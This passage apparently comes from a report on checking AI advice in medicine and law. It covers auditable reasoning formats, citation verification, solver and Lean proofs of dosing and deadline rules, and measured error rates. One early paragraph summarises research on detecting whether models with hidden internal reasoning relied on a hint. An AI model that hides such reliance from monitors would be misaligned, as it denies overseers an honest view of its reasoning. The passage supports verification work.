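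Hidden reasoning also interferes with the earlier checks. The model generated the dose from the question and its hidden reasoning, so a verifier who runs only the question and the visible answer through a trusted copy is testing a different input, and the comparison may fail even if the provider was honest. To avoid this, the provider can put a hash of the full reasoning in the generation record when it gives the answer, and keep the text for an auditor or a court. The auditor could then also compare a sample of summaries with the full reasoning. A hospital should ask for this in its contract, because if the provider deletes the text and cannot repeat the run exactly, nobody can reconstruct it.

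Some experimental models do most of their reasoning in internal numbers that are never turned into words. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried to detect when such models relied on a hint, either from the numbers themselves or by translating them back into text. On mathematics and general questions, success depended more on the task and on the tester's access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. An auditor inside the provider might therefore be able to detect this reliance without readable reasoning, but a doctor without access to the internals could not.

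### Reasoning that software can audit

One remedy is to make the model reason in a fixed format. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to write each step like a line of computer code, with a name, an input and an output. For the 83-year-old who weighs 72 kg, the reasoning might look like this:

1. get_data("age") → 83
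2. check_rule("80 or older", 83) → 1
3. get_data("weight") → 72
4. check_rule("60 or less", 72) → 0
5. get_data("creatinine") → 1.8
6. check_rule("1.5 or more", 1.8) → 1
7. add_up(1, 0, 1) → 2

Simple software can then check that the model tested every rule once and added up correctly, which it could not do reliably with ordinary prose.

Leng and colleagues tried such audits on medical calculations that apply a list of rules to a patient's notes. In 14% of cases the model skipped or repeated a rule. Its answers were right 21% of the time in those cases and 47% of the time in the rest. It added up the points wrongly in 20% of cases, with a similar drop in accuracy. Using the auditable format did not reduce overall accuracy. The model got 43% of the problems right, compared with 38% for the same model trained to reason in ordinary prose.

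A failed audit is therefore a good reason to reject an answer, but more than half of the answers that passed were also wrong. An audit can also flag harmless errors. In formula-based calculations, the arithmetic failed a strict check in 49% of cases, but this didn't affect accuracy, probably because the benchmark accepts small numerical differences.

They also tried an audit that needs no handwritten checks: it learns which sequences of steps are common and treats unusual ones as suspect. With one version, the most typical third of the formula calculations were right 97% of the time, compared with 72% for the least typical third. But for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the rule-based problems, typical reasoning was right less often than unusual reasoning (32% against 46%), though that difference could be due to chance. A hospital would have to test this kind of audit separately for each model and task.

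None of this shows that the steps caused the answer. The steps look like code, but no computer executes them as code. The model writes each output itself, so it could write "→ 2" and then recommend the standard dose. The format makes errors easier to find, but checking faithfulness still requires the tests described above.

### Computing the answer from the recorded steps

A stronger design uses a program instead of the model to make the final decision. Leng and colleagues mention earlier systems in which the model writes a program and a computer runs it. For apixaban, the model could extract the age, weight and creatinine from the notes, and a short program checked by the hospital would count the conditions met and return the dose. The extracted values determine the dose because the program has no other input. If someone changes the creatinine from 1.8 to 1.1, the program always returns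 the standard dose.

A hidden influence can still affect the values the model extracts. A hint in the question might lead it to record a weight of 60 kg when the notes list 61, or to use an old blood test. A nurse can find such an error by comparing three numbers with the notes, which is much easier than finding a hidden influence in a page of prose. The checks on sources and formal rules cover whether the program states the rule correctly.

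Many decisions don't fit into a short program. For these, a provider could call a model twice, first to write down the relevant facts and rules, and then to give a recommendation with only that text as its prompt. The text must not contain a conclusion, or the second call may just copy it. With this design, the earlier checks provide some evidence about what caused the recommendation. A proof of inference for the second call shows that its prompt contained only the recorded steps, so the doctor's remark about the standard dose could have affected the recommendation only through those steps. But the model can still use knowledge that isn't in the prompt. Given an age and a creatinine level, it may apply a dosing rule that the recorded steps don't include.

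Both designs ignore anything the first step leaves out. The apixaban program has no input for whether the patient fell twice last week or takes another drug that raises the risk of bleeding. For a deadline program, someone has to decide whether the period runs from the date on the letter or from its delivery, and that choice may matter more than the arithmetic. A sensible system would record the choice as a separate input, with the name of the lawyer who made it.

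## Checking the recommendation against sources and formal rules

A program that computes a dose or a deadline can give a wrong answer if the rule it applies is wrong, so someone has to compare that rule with the prescribing information or the statute. When a model gives advice in prose, someone has to compare the advice with every source it cites. These checks don't require the model's weights, the random seed or a proof of inference, and they work just as well on advice from a human colleague.

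### Three checks on a cited source

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the answer's claim, or does not apply to the case. A later court may have overturned it, a new edition may have replaced it, or it may concern different patients.

The easiest failure to miss is a source that does not apply to the case. For example, the criteria for the reduced dose of apixaban apply to patients with atrial fibrillation. Suppose a system quotes them to justify the reduced dose for a patient with a new blood clot in the leg. The quotation is accurate and comes from the current edition of a real document, but that document gives a different dosing schedule for clots, which does not use these criteria. A doctor who follows the link and finds the quoted sentence may not check any further.

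Whether a legal source supports a claim depends on even more conditions. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings, the status of the source and its relation to the claim. A genuine ruling from another state may fail to support the claim because of jurisdiction alone.

According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a database lookup catches an invented case, but only a careful reading shows whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. To find out whether a later court has set the case aside, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions.

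### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that the database had reached 2,334 cases. The number of new cases he logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

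The database cannot provide an error rate, because it includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors. Better tools may explain more of the decline than better models do. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. Several newer generations have come out since, but a model that looks up each case relies less on memory.

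*Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (Blaze News, 2026) gives a breakdown of about 1,800 of these cases by type of error, which suggests which checks would have caught them. About 1,500 cases involved invented case law, 750 misrepresented case law and 500 false quotations, with some cases involving more than one. Only about 30 involved outdated advice and 15 repealed laws. The last two figures are probably too low, because a judge can discover within a minute that a case does not exist, while an outdated case looks normal. In one British immigration case from November 2025 that Charlotin lists, a lawyer had relied on one invented case and misrepresented four real ones, so checking that the cited cases existed would have exposed only one of the five errors.

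Asking a model to correct its own errors is a poor substitute for checking its output. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

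Software can catch most invented citations if it has a nearly complete list of real cases. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. But *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns that the coverage of the reference data determines the error rate a study reports. If the database lacks a genuine case, the software will flag it as invented. A lawyer should therefore check other sources before concluding that a missing case is fake.

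Courts have begun to write some of these checks into their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A filer could meet this requirement while citing an overturned case, although other professional duties would still forbid relying on it.

### Whether legal sources support the claim

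In *Hallucination‐Free?*, a preregistered study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal documents before answering. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. These figures, from 2024, are the most quoted error rates for legal research tools.

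Later uses of this figure illustrate two of the checks. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* describes the result as fabricated citations in 17% to 33% of responses. The cited study exists, but its figures include wrong answers and unsupported claims as well as invented cases. Other sources use the numbers as if they described today's products. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites the rate of about one query in six as a recent finding, though the tests were more than two years old by then. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover the companies' newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé.

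Newer evidence is more favourable but measures something different. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 questions on American law to three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half the score, and graders also considered whether suitable authority supported the answer. LawNext (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than the lawyers. But a lawyer cannot tell from an average score which answers to distrust. In April 2026 an American appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026).

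A firm could use a second model to check the citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from briefs into which they had inserted errors modelled on real filings. GPT-5, working in several steps with access to tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 55.0%. Together these figures imply that about 41% of its alarms were correct, or about 120 false alarms for every 84 errors found. All five models struggled with the subtler errors. GPT-5 took 15 steps per excerpt on average, so a long brief would be slow to check. The check may still be worthwhile if a person reviews the alarms, since reading only the flagged passages is quicker than reading all of them.

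Even a brief with perfect citations can harm the client. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. They also conceded points unnecessarily and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, an omission that no citation check can detect.

### Whether medical sources support the claim

Early chatbots invented both medical and legal references. In 2023, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write 30 short medical papers. Of the 115 references it supplied, 47% did not exist, 46% were real but had wrong details, and 7% were real and accurate.

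Models that search the web can cite real pages that don't support what the models write. In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Wu and colleagues asked seven models 800 medical questions. A program split each answer into single statements and used a language model to compare each statement with its cited sources, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements had no support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with the program.

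Those models are now several generations old, so current ones may have different error rates. A hospital can apply the method to its own system, where the rate per statement will still differ from the rate per answer. If 5% of statements lack support and the errors are independent, an answer with ten statements has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. An unsupported statement may still be true, so the method measures how far a doctor can rely on the citations, not how often the advice is wrong.

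A real source can also cite an invented reference. Fortune (2026) describes a study of such references in published biomedical research and notes that experts are no less likely to be fooled. A model could therefore accurately cite a real article for a claim that rests on a paper that does not exist. The system should cite the official prescribing information for a dose where possible, because a regulator has reviewed it.

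### From a statute to a proof

Checking a citation does not show that the conclusion follows from the source. If the rule is precise enough, software can check that as well. Take an invented statute with two sentences: "A person may sue for an injury within two years. Time does not run while that person is under 18." A client suffered an injury on 1 March 2023 and turned 18 on 1 September 2024. Someone, or a language model, first translates the case and the statute into a formal version:

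1. Fact: injury = 1 March 2023
2. Fact: eighteenth birthday = 1 September 2024
3. Rule: start = the later of injury and eighteenth birthday
4. Rule: last day = start + 2 years

To prove that the last day is 1 September 2026, the lawyer's software can use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. The software adds the opposite of the conclusion, that the last day is some other date, to the formulas for the facts and rules. No values satisfy all the formulas together, because the rules fix the start at 1 September 2024 and the last day two years later, so the conclusion follows from the facts and rules. If the solver did find such values, it would show them as a counterexample.

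This method fails if the facts and rules contradict each other. No values can then satisfy them, whatever the conclusion, so the solver will seem to prove anything. For example, a model might find two court decisions and record both that a period starts on the date of a letter and that it starts on the later date of delivery. The solver would then "prove" that the deadline is any date it is asked to check. The software must therefore first check that the facts and rules can all be true together.

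With the proof checker Lean, by contrast, a person or a language model writes out the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by the permitted rules. The kernel rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote the proof. The certificate is a file containing the definitions, the assumed facts and rules, the conclusion, and the steps between them. An expert for the opposing side could check it years later without access to the model that wrote it.

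A proof of inference would show which model wrote "1 September 2026". The Lean certificate shows that this date follows from the listed facts and rules, regardless of which model or person suggested it. The certificate is much closer to what the client wants to know, but it depends entirely on those facts and rules being correct.

### When the translation leaves something out

Suppose the translator leaves out the statute's second sentence and writes the third line as "start = injury". The last day to sue becomes 1 March 2025. The solver finds no counterexample and Lean accepts the proof, because that date follows from the rules as translated. If the client consults a lawyer on 1 June 2025, the software will report that the claim is three months too late, when the client still has 15 months to sue.

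A stronger proof checker would not help, because the missing sentence never reached the checker. This is a formalisation gap, a difference between a rule and its translation. The gap can also come from a detail that the statute does not settle, such as whether the day on which time starts counts as the first day of the two years. If it does, the last day is 31 August 2026.

In medicine, mismatched units can create the same gap. The apixaban rule uses a creatinine limit of 1.5 mg/dL, but many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where a normal result may be 80. A program that ignores the units will compare 80 with 1.5 and classify almost every patient as having poor kidney function. Its proofs will be valid, but some patients will get too little of the drug to prevent a stroke.

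Tests can find some of these errors. A lawyer could write down the right answer for a 16-year-old, a 30-year-old and someone injured on their eighteenth birthday, and reject any translation that gets one wrong. But someone who forgot the exception while translating the statute may forget to test it too, so a different person should write the tests.

A solver can also check a rule against every possible case. The lawyer might state that no one's time to sue should run out before they turn twenty, and ask the solver for a counterexample. For the faulty translation, it could return the case of a child injured at five whose time ran out at seven. This check works because the lawyer stated the protection for children separately from the rule meant to contain it.

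### Clinical rules that forget a patient

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) applied this method to clinical rules. It tested the solver Z3 on 832 synthetic sets of rules, each paired with a safety requirement, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. In one set, a guard blocked an anti-inflammatory drug for a patient on a blood thinner, but a higher-priority rule allowed it again.

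| Method | Violations found, out of 612 | False alarms, out of 220 safe sets | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random test cases for each set | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random testing missed violations that required an unusual combination of conditions or a particular sequence of visits. Three doctors reviewed 30 of the sets and, by majority vote, found 16 of 20 violations, with one false alarm. They caught all the simple violations but only one of the four most complicated.

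GPT-5.5 found as many violations as the solver, Z3, so a hospital would not detect more errors by replacing a strong model with Z3. However, when Z3 finds no violation, it has covered every possible input, while a model's verdict is a judgment that may be wrong next time. Z3 is also about 2,000 times faster, so the hospital could recheck its rules after every edit. The solver software needs testing too. During the study, it briefly reported rules as safe when the solver had run out of time, until the researchers fixed the fault.

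The researchers also translated parts of three published guidelines, first correctly and then with a deliberate error. The guideline for babies with a fever lists several warning signs that rule out sending the baby home. When the translation left out one of them, a high count of a type of white blood cell, the solver found a case in which the rules would discharge a 22-day-old baby with that sign. In a guideline on dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, replacing "or" with "and" would have left some patients untreated.

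These errors resemble the missing sentence in the deadline example. The solver found them because the separate safety requirement still contained the correct condition. If that requirement had contained the same mistake, the solver would have declared the rules safe. The study, by employees of a care provider called Waymark, acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the specification and that nobody has yet shown it for a live clinical system.

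### Rules with exceptions to exceptions

Once a rule is in formal form, software can apply it more consistently than a language model can. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with several layers of exceptions. One was an invented law about spacecraft crews. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt. If A stands for the basic requirement, B for the age exemption, C for an orbital mission and D for 1,000 hours, then a pilot qualifies on this point if

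A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this pilot in all three runs, apparently because it treated the experience exemption as dependent on age. In March 2026 it got 61 of 68 spacecraft cases right. The researchers ran each of the seven failures ten more times, and it got all 70 runs wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped. When they changed the prompt to emphasise exemptions, wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model used in that test also approved 20 people who did not qualify.

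A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 right, although its name had not changed and the researchers knew of no announced update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. A firm that had tested either model in March would not have known how accurate it was in April.

In Simpson and colleagues' own system, language models write the rules and a solver applies them. It scored 68 out of 68 both times, but its own rules defined the right answers, so it could not have scored lower. Nine tasks from LegalBench, an outside benchmark, provide better evidence. On 949 cases, the system was more accurate than each of three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. The researchers work for Aethis, which is developing the system and testing it with British immigration solicitors, who still make the decisions. The strongest models have also caught up on most of the original tests,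 so the argument for using a solver now depends more on its consistency than on a large gap in accuracy.

Simpson and colleagues' system must find all the relevant legal text, translate it correctly, and then apply it. The solver guarantees only the last step.

### Choosing the right statute and reading the facts

A system that handles real cases must decide which rules apply before a solver can use them. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Chinese criminal law, called L4M (also known as L4L). One language model extracts facts and relevant articles of law from a prosecutor's perspective, and another does so from a defence lawyer's. A third translates their findings into formulas, and the Z3 solver checks them. If the formulas conflict, Z3 identifies a small set that cannot all be true, and the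 models revise only those, up to three times. A final model writes the judgment.

In one example, a man with earler drug convictions sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The prosecuting model cited the article on repeat offenders, and the defending model cited the one on confessions. Z3 confirmed that both applied and that the amount limited the sentence to three years. The system proposed two years, while the real court imposed 14 months. Both sentences are within the legal range, and the formal rules do not determine which is right.

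The tests also show that consistent results can be based on the wrong articles. About 94% of L4M's results were consistent with the articles it had chosen and within their sentencing ranges. But only 31% of the general provisions it chose, such as those on repeat offenders, were right, and it found only 40% of those that applied. The best competing model scored 17% and 41%. L4M did better on the articles that define particular crimes, where 78% of its choices were right and it found 72% of those that applied.

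When L4M chose the legal articles itself, its sentences were off by an average of 17.3 months, slightly worse than the 16.0 months for Claude 4 Sonnet without a solver. When the researchers supplied the right articles, L4M's error fell to 12.1 months, the lowest of all the systems. The solver therefore seems to help most after someone has found the right law. Chen and colleagues have not extended the system to case law, vague standards or provisions that lawmakers deliberately left ambiguous.

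Facts raise a similar problem. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about tables and proves its answers in Lean. A tool reads a cell and records the result. Ren calls this attestation, although no chip signs the record. An approved mapping then assigns the cell a meaning. The language model proposes an answer and a proof, and the system labels the answer verified only if Lean accepts the proof and every fact in it comes from a recorded tool result. Otherwise, the system declines to answer. The certificate includes the Lean file, the tool results and the history of attempts.

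The tool could record that the top row of a patient's blood test table contains 1.8, and the mapping could state that that row is the latest creatinine result. If the hospital's software lists the oldest result first, the mapping is wrong, and Lean will certify the wrong kidney function for every patient. Ren acknowledges that a wrong mapping can lead Lean to certify a wrong claim.

Ren's system got all 120 test questions right when it was given a prepared formal version of each one, compared with 114 for the same model with the same tools but no Lean proof. When a language model translated the questions instead, the share of correct answers fell to 84% or 88%, depending on the model. Only 3.3% or 1.7% of the questions were mistranslated, and most of the other failures were ambiguous questions or cases where the system gave no answer. But a mistranslated question can still lead to a valid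 proof, so the reader gets no warning of the error.

The system also followed the evidence it was given more consistently. Ren changed figures in some tables so that they contradicted well-known facts, for example making Mont Blanc lower than Monte Rosa. Claude Sonnet with ordinary tools followed the table in 80% to 90% of cases, while Ren's system did so every time. This could matter for a patient with an unusual test result, since the model should use that result rather than a more typical one. But so far Ren has tested the system only on single tables, not on medical records or legal files.

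### Checking reasoning that stays partly in prose

Most advice mixes calculations with judgments that nobody has turned into formulas. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a model's written reasoning into labelled steps. Software checks the calculations and makes sure that no step relies on a later one. A language model then judges whether the remaining steps follow from their stated premises. If a step fails, the original model gets a description of the error and tries again.

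A model lists the facts and requirements of the problem before it receives the reasoning, which would be useful for legal advice. If it received the reasoning first, it might leave out a requirement that the reasoning had broken. In the deadline example, the model might list the exception for children and then detect that the reasoning never mentions it.

With the strongest model tested, VeryTrace raised the score on 30 competition mathematics problems from 83% to 90%, or two more problems solved. On robot planning, the success rate rose from 60% to 89%. On stories about family relationships, it reached 70%, no better than a simpler method in which the model generates questions to check its own work. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these stories contained less that the mechanical checks could test. They did not test medical or legal advice, but much of it consists of similar inferences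 from ordinary language, so the gains there may be small. Sound reasoning can also pass VeryTrace's checks even if it had no influence on the answer.

### What formal rules can handle in each field

| Task | Suited to formal rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | Yes | They depend on numbers, units and conditions that an official document lists |
| Drug interactions | Mostly | Software can check every listed pair, but many warnings depend on the dose or the patient |
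| Eligibility for a treatment, benefit or visa | Mostly | The law or guideline lists the conditions, though some, such as "good character", require judgment |
| Filing deadlines | Mostly | The date arithmetic is exact, but people may dispute when the period began |
| Differential diagnosis | No | The list of possible illnesses is open, and each finding only makes some of them more likely |
| Reasonableness | No | Lawmakers left the standard open so that courts could weigh all the circumstances |
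| Conflicting precedents | In part | Software can work out the result under each precedent, but cannot settle which one a court will follow |

A solver can still check part of a task that is unsuited to formal rules as a whole. No solver can produce a full differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that might explain a patient's symptoms. But a solver can check that a hospital's rules always put a heart attack on the list when a patient has crushing chest pain.

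A task suited to formal rules can also include a question that requires judgment. Many laws start the period for suing when the injured person should reasonably have discovered the injury. Software can add two years to that date, but a lawyer has to choose the date. If the lawyer lets a language model choose it and shows the client only the proof, the client may think that logic also settled the date, on which the case depends.

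### Can anyone challenge a formal rule?

One objection to these systems is that they make an interpretation look like mathematics. A judge who sees that Lean has verified a deadline may think too little about who decided how to count the days. Some laws are vague on purpose, and anyone who translates them precisely will decide questions that lawmakers left open.

The usual reply is that someone has to interpret the rule anyway, and a formal version at least makes the choice visible. A language model writing a page of advice may count the first day toward a deadline without mentioning it. In a formal version, that choice appears on a particular line, so the opposing lawyer can point to it, propose another reading and see how the deadline changes. Simpson and colleagues describe this as moving uncertainty to a place where people can audit it, and Ren likewise treats disputes about mappings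 and sources as matters for auditors. When precedents conflict, the software can show both possible deadlines and the decision behind each, which is more useful to a lawyer than one confident answer.

This reply is convincing for choices that someone wrote down, but weaker for omissions. The faulty deadline rule has no line about children that anyone could dispute. Simpson and colleagues' system links each formal rule to the passage it came from, but every link in the faulty version would be correct, because the first sentence of the statute does set a two-year limit. To find the omission, someone would have to go through the statute sentence by sentence and record which formal rule covers each one, or why none does. They would then see that no rule covers the exception for children.

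Someone also has to read the formal rules. We can't expect clients to do this, and few lawyers or doctors read solver code, so the provider should print each rule in plain language beside the source passage it translates. The reviewer should compare the two before seeing the proof, because a valid proof may make a wrong translation look more trustworthy.

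## Measuring whether verified recommendations are correct

Even a perfect translation of a dosing rule can lead to the wrong dose if the patient's data are wrong. The apixaban rule halves the dose for a patient with atrial fibrillation who meets at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. A 78-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL meets the last two, so she should take 2.5 mg twice a day instead of 5 mg. If a nurse enters her weight as 68 kg, she seems to meet only one condition, and the system recommends 5 mg.

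All the checks described so far can pass for this answer, even though 5 mg is twice the dose the woman should take. The log is intact, a rerun gives the same output and the proof of inference is valid. The written reasoning accurately gives her weight of 68 kg as a reason for the standard dose, and Lean would certify that 5 mg follows from the recorded facts.

Even with the right weight, the recommendation may be wrong. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, also recommends halving a 5 mg dose for patients who take certain other drugs, such as the antifungal itraconazole, and avoiding the combination if the dose is already 2.5 mg. If nobody recorded that the woman takes itraconazole, the system would recommend 2.5 mg, which would follow the three conditions but still be wrong. Comparing the entered weight with her previous one would probably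 catch a wrong weight, and asking her what medicines she takes could catch the missing drug, both without involving the model.

### Applying a measured error rate to one answer

Process evidence can still support a claim about correctness by linking an answer to a model whose error rate has been measured. For example, if a hospital has measured how often a model recommends the wrong dose, proof that the same model produced the answer a patient received lets the hospital apply that error rate to the answer.

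Suppose specialists work out the right dose for 1,000 past patients, and the model gets 12 of them wrong. Its error rate is 1.2%, but another 1,000 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. A common formula for the range of plausible rates, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. A hospital system that gives 10,000 such answers a day should therefore expect between 70 and 210 wrong doses a day, if its patients resemble those in the test.

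Now suppose the provider secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model that gets 6% of doses wrong. The overall error rate becomes

0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.68%

This is still within the interval, so a hospital that only counts errors might not notice the switch. But a patient whose question went to the cheaper model faced five times the risk. A proof of inference for that patient's answer would show which model produced it, and so which error rate applies.

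The rate is also an average over easy and difficult cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients were close to one of the rule's limits, and 10 of the 12 errors were among them. The model then got 20% of the close cases wrong and only 0.2% of the others. A doctor treating a patient close to a limit needs the 20% figure, but it comes from only 50 cases, so its interval is wide, from about 11% to 33%.

### When the measured rate no longer applies

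| Difference between the test and actual use | Why the error rate may change | What process evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients or clients | A kidney ward has more close cases than a general clinic | Nothing, unless someone compares the two groups |
| Another country or state | The right answer may differ | Which edition of a source the model received |
| New instructions or prompt format | The model may answer differently | Whether the instructions match those in the test |
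| The test used the original model, but patients get the integer model | Rounding changes some answers | Which version ran |
| Staff enter the facts in a hurry | The test cases had no typing errors | What staff entered, but not whether it was true |
| The model saw the test cases in training | The score partly measures memory | Whether the provider committed to the model before anyone chose the cases |

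The correct recommendation for the woman with atrial fibrillation can depend on the country. If her creatinine level were 1.8, a formula doctors commonly use for drug dosing would put her kidney function at about 24 mL per minute. The American rule would still give 2.5 mg, but Medsinfo's *Eliquis PI*, an edition of the Australian prescribing information, rules out apixaban below 25 mL per minute. A test marked with American answers would therefore accept a dose that the Australian document rules out.

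Exam scores are an especially poor substitute for a test on a hospital's own cases. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and the ranking of models could even reverse. They also describe five difficult scenarios in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those that doctors considered essential for safety. A hospital should therefore count dangerous errors separately, because a model can make them and still get a high overall score.

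### Proving a test score

A provider that advertises an error rate of 1.2% may have trained its model on the test questions, or tested a different model. Attested hardware can sign a test score, as the section on attestation explained. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, propose a cryptographic alternative:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on how to calculate the score, and the auditor sets the range it will accept.
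2. The provider commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test cases and send them to the provider.
4. The provider runs the committed model on those cases and proves its score without revealing the weights.

This order prevents the provider from adjusting the model to the test. Each set of cases can be used this way only once, because the provider has then seen the cases and can train its next model on them.

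By default, the score is a loss. Each case adds −ln p to it, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so a lower total is better. A model can have a lower loss than another and still make more errors. Suppose one model assigns the right dose a probability of 0.6 in each of two cases. Its loss is 1.02, and its preferred dose is right both times. Another model assigns the right dose 0.99 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, where it prefers a wrong dose at 0.55. Its loss is 0.81, though it makes an error. The auditor can choose other scores, such as the difference in loss between two groups of patients, and a hospital should ask for one that is closer to the number of wrong doses.

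Liang and colleagues calculated the published timings by timing the main operations separately, mostly on synthetic numbers, and adding up the results, rather than by timing complete proofs for trained models. For a text of 512 tokens, the estimated proving time was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. At that speed, proving 1,000 short cases one at a time for the largest model would take about 36 hours on one GPU.

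The method also uses an integer copy of the model, so the score applies to that copy. Its commitments rely on elliptic curves, while those of FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, so a hospital could not simply compare the commitment in a test certificate with the one in a later proof of inference. Someone would have to show that both refer to the same weights. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee that a model is safe or fit for use.

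### The same model with and without its users

A model's own error rate can differ greatly from that of the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. When the researchers gave the full scenarios to three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than a control group, most of whom used internet searches or their own knowledge.

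Accuracy was lost in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A proof of inference would have been equally valid for both answers.

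These models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. A provider that wants to show that its new model has solved the problem has to test it with people, because Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do.

Doctors give a model better information, but they do not always benefit from its answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Later results are better. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on treatment decisions than those without it, though they took longer.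 In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

The 1.2% error rate is therefore how often the model's recommendations are wrong when it gets the right facts. To learn how often patients will be prescribed the wrong dose, the hospital has to check what doctors prescribe after reading the recommendation.

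### Whether patients do better

One patient's outcome cannot show whether a dose was right, because some patients bleed even on the right dose and many are unharmed by a wrong one, so researchers have to compare large groups. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without AI advice. The study enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics.

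Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial rules out a large harm or benefit in overall treatment failure, but cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. Expert reviewers rated notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, but this better-rated care did not produce a clear improvement in outcomes.

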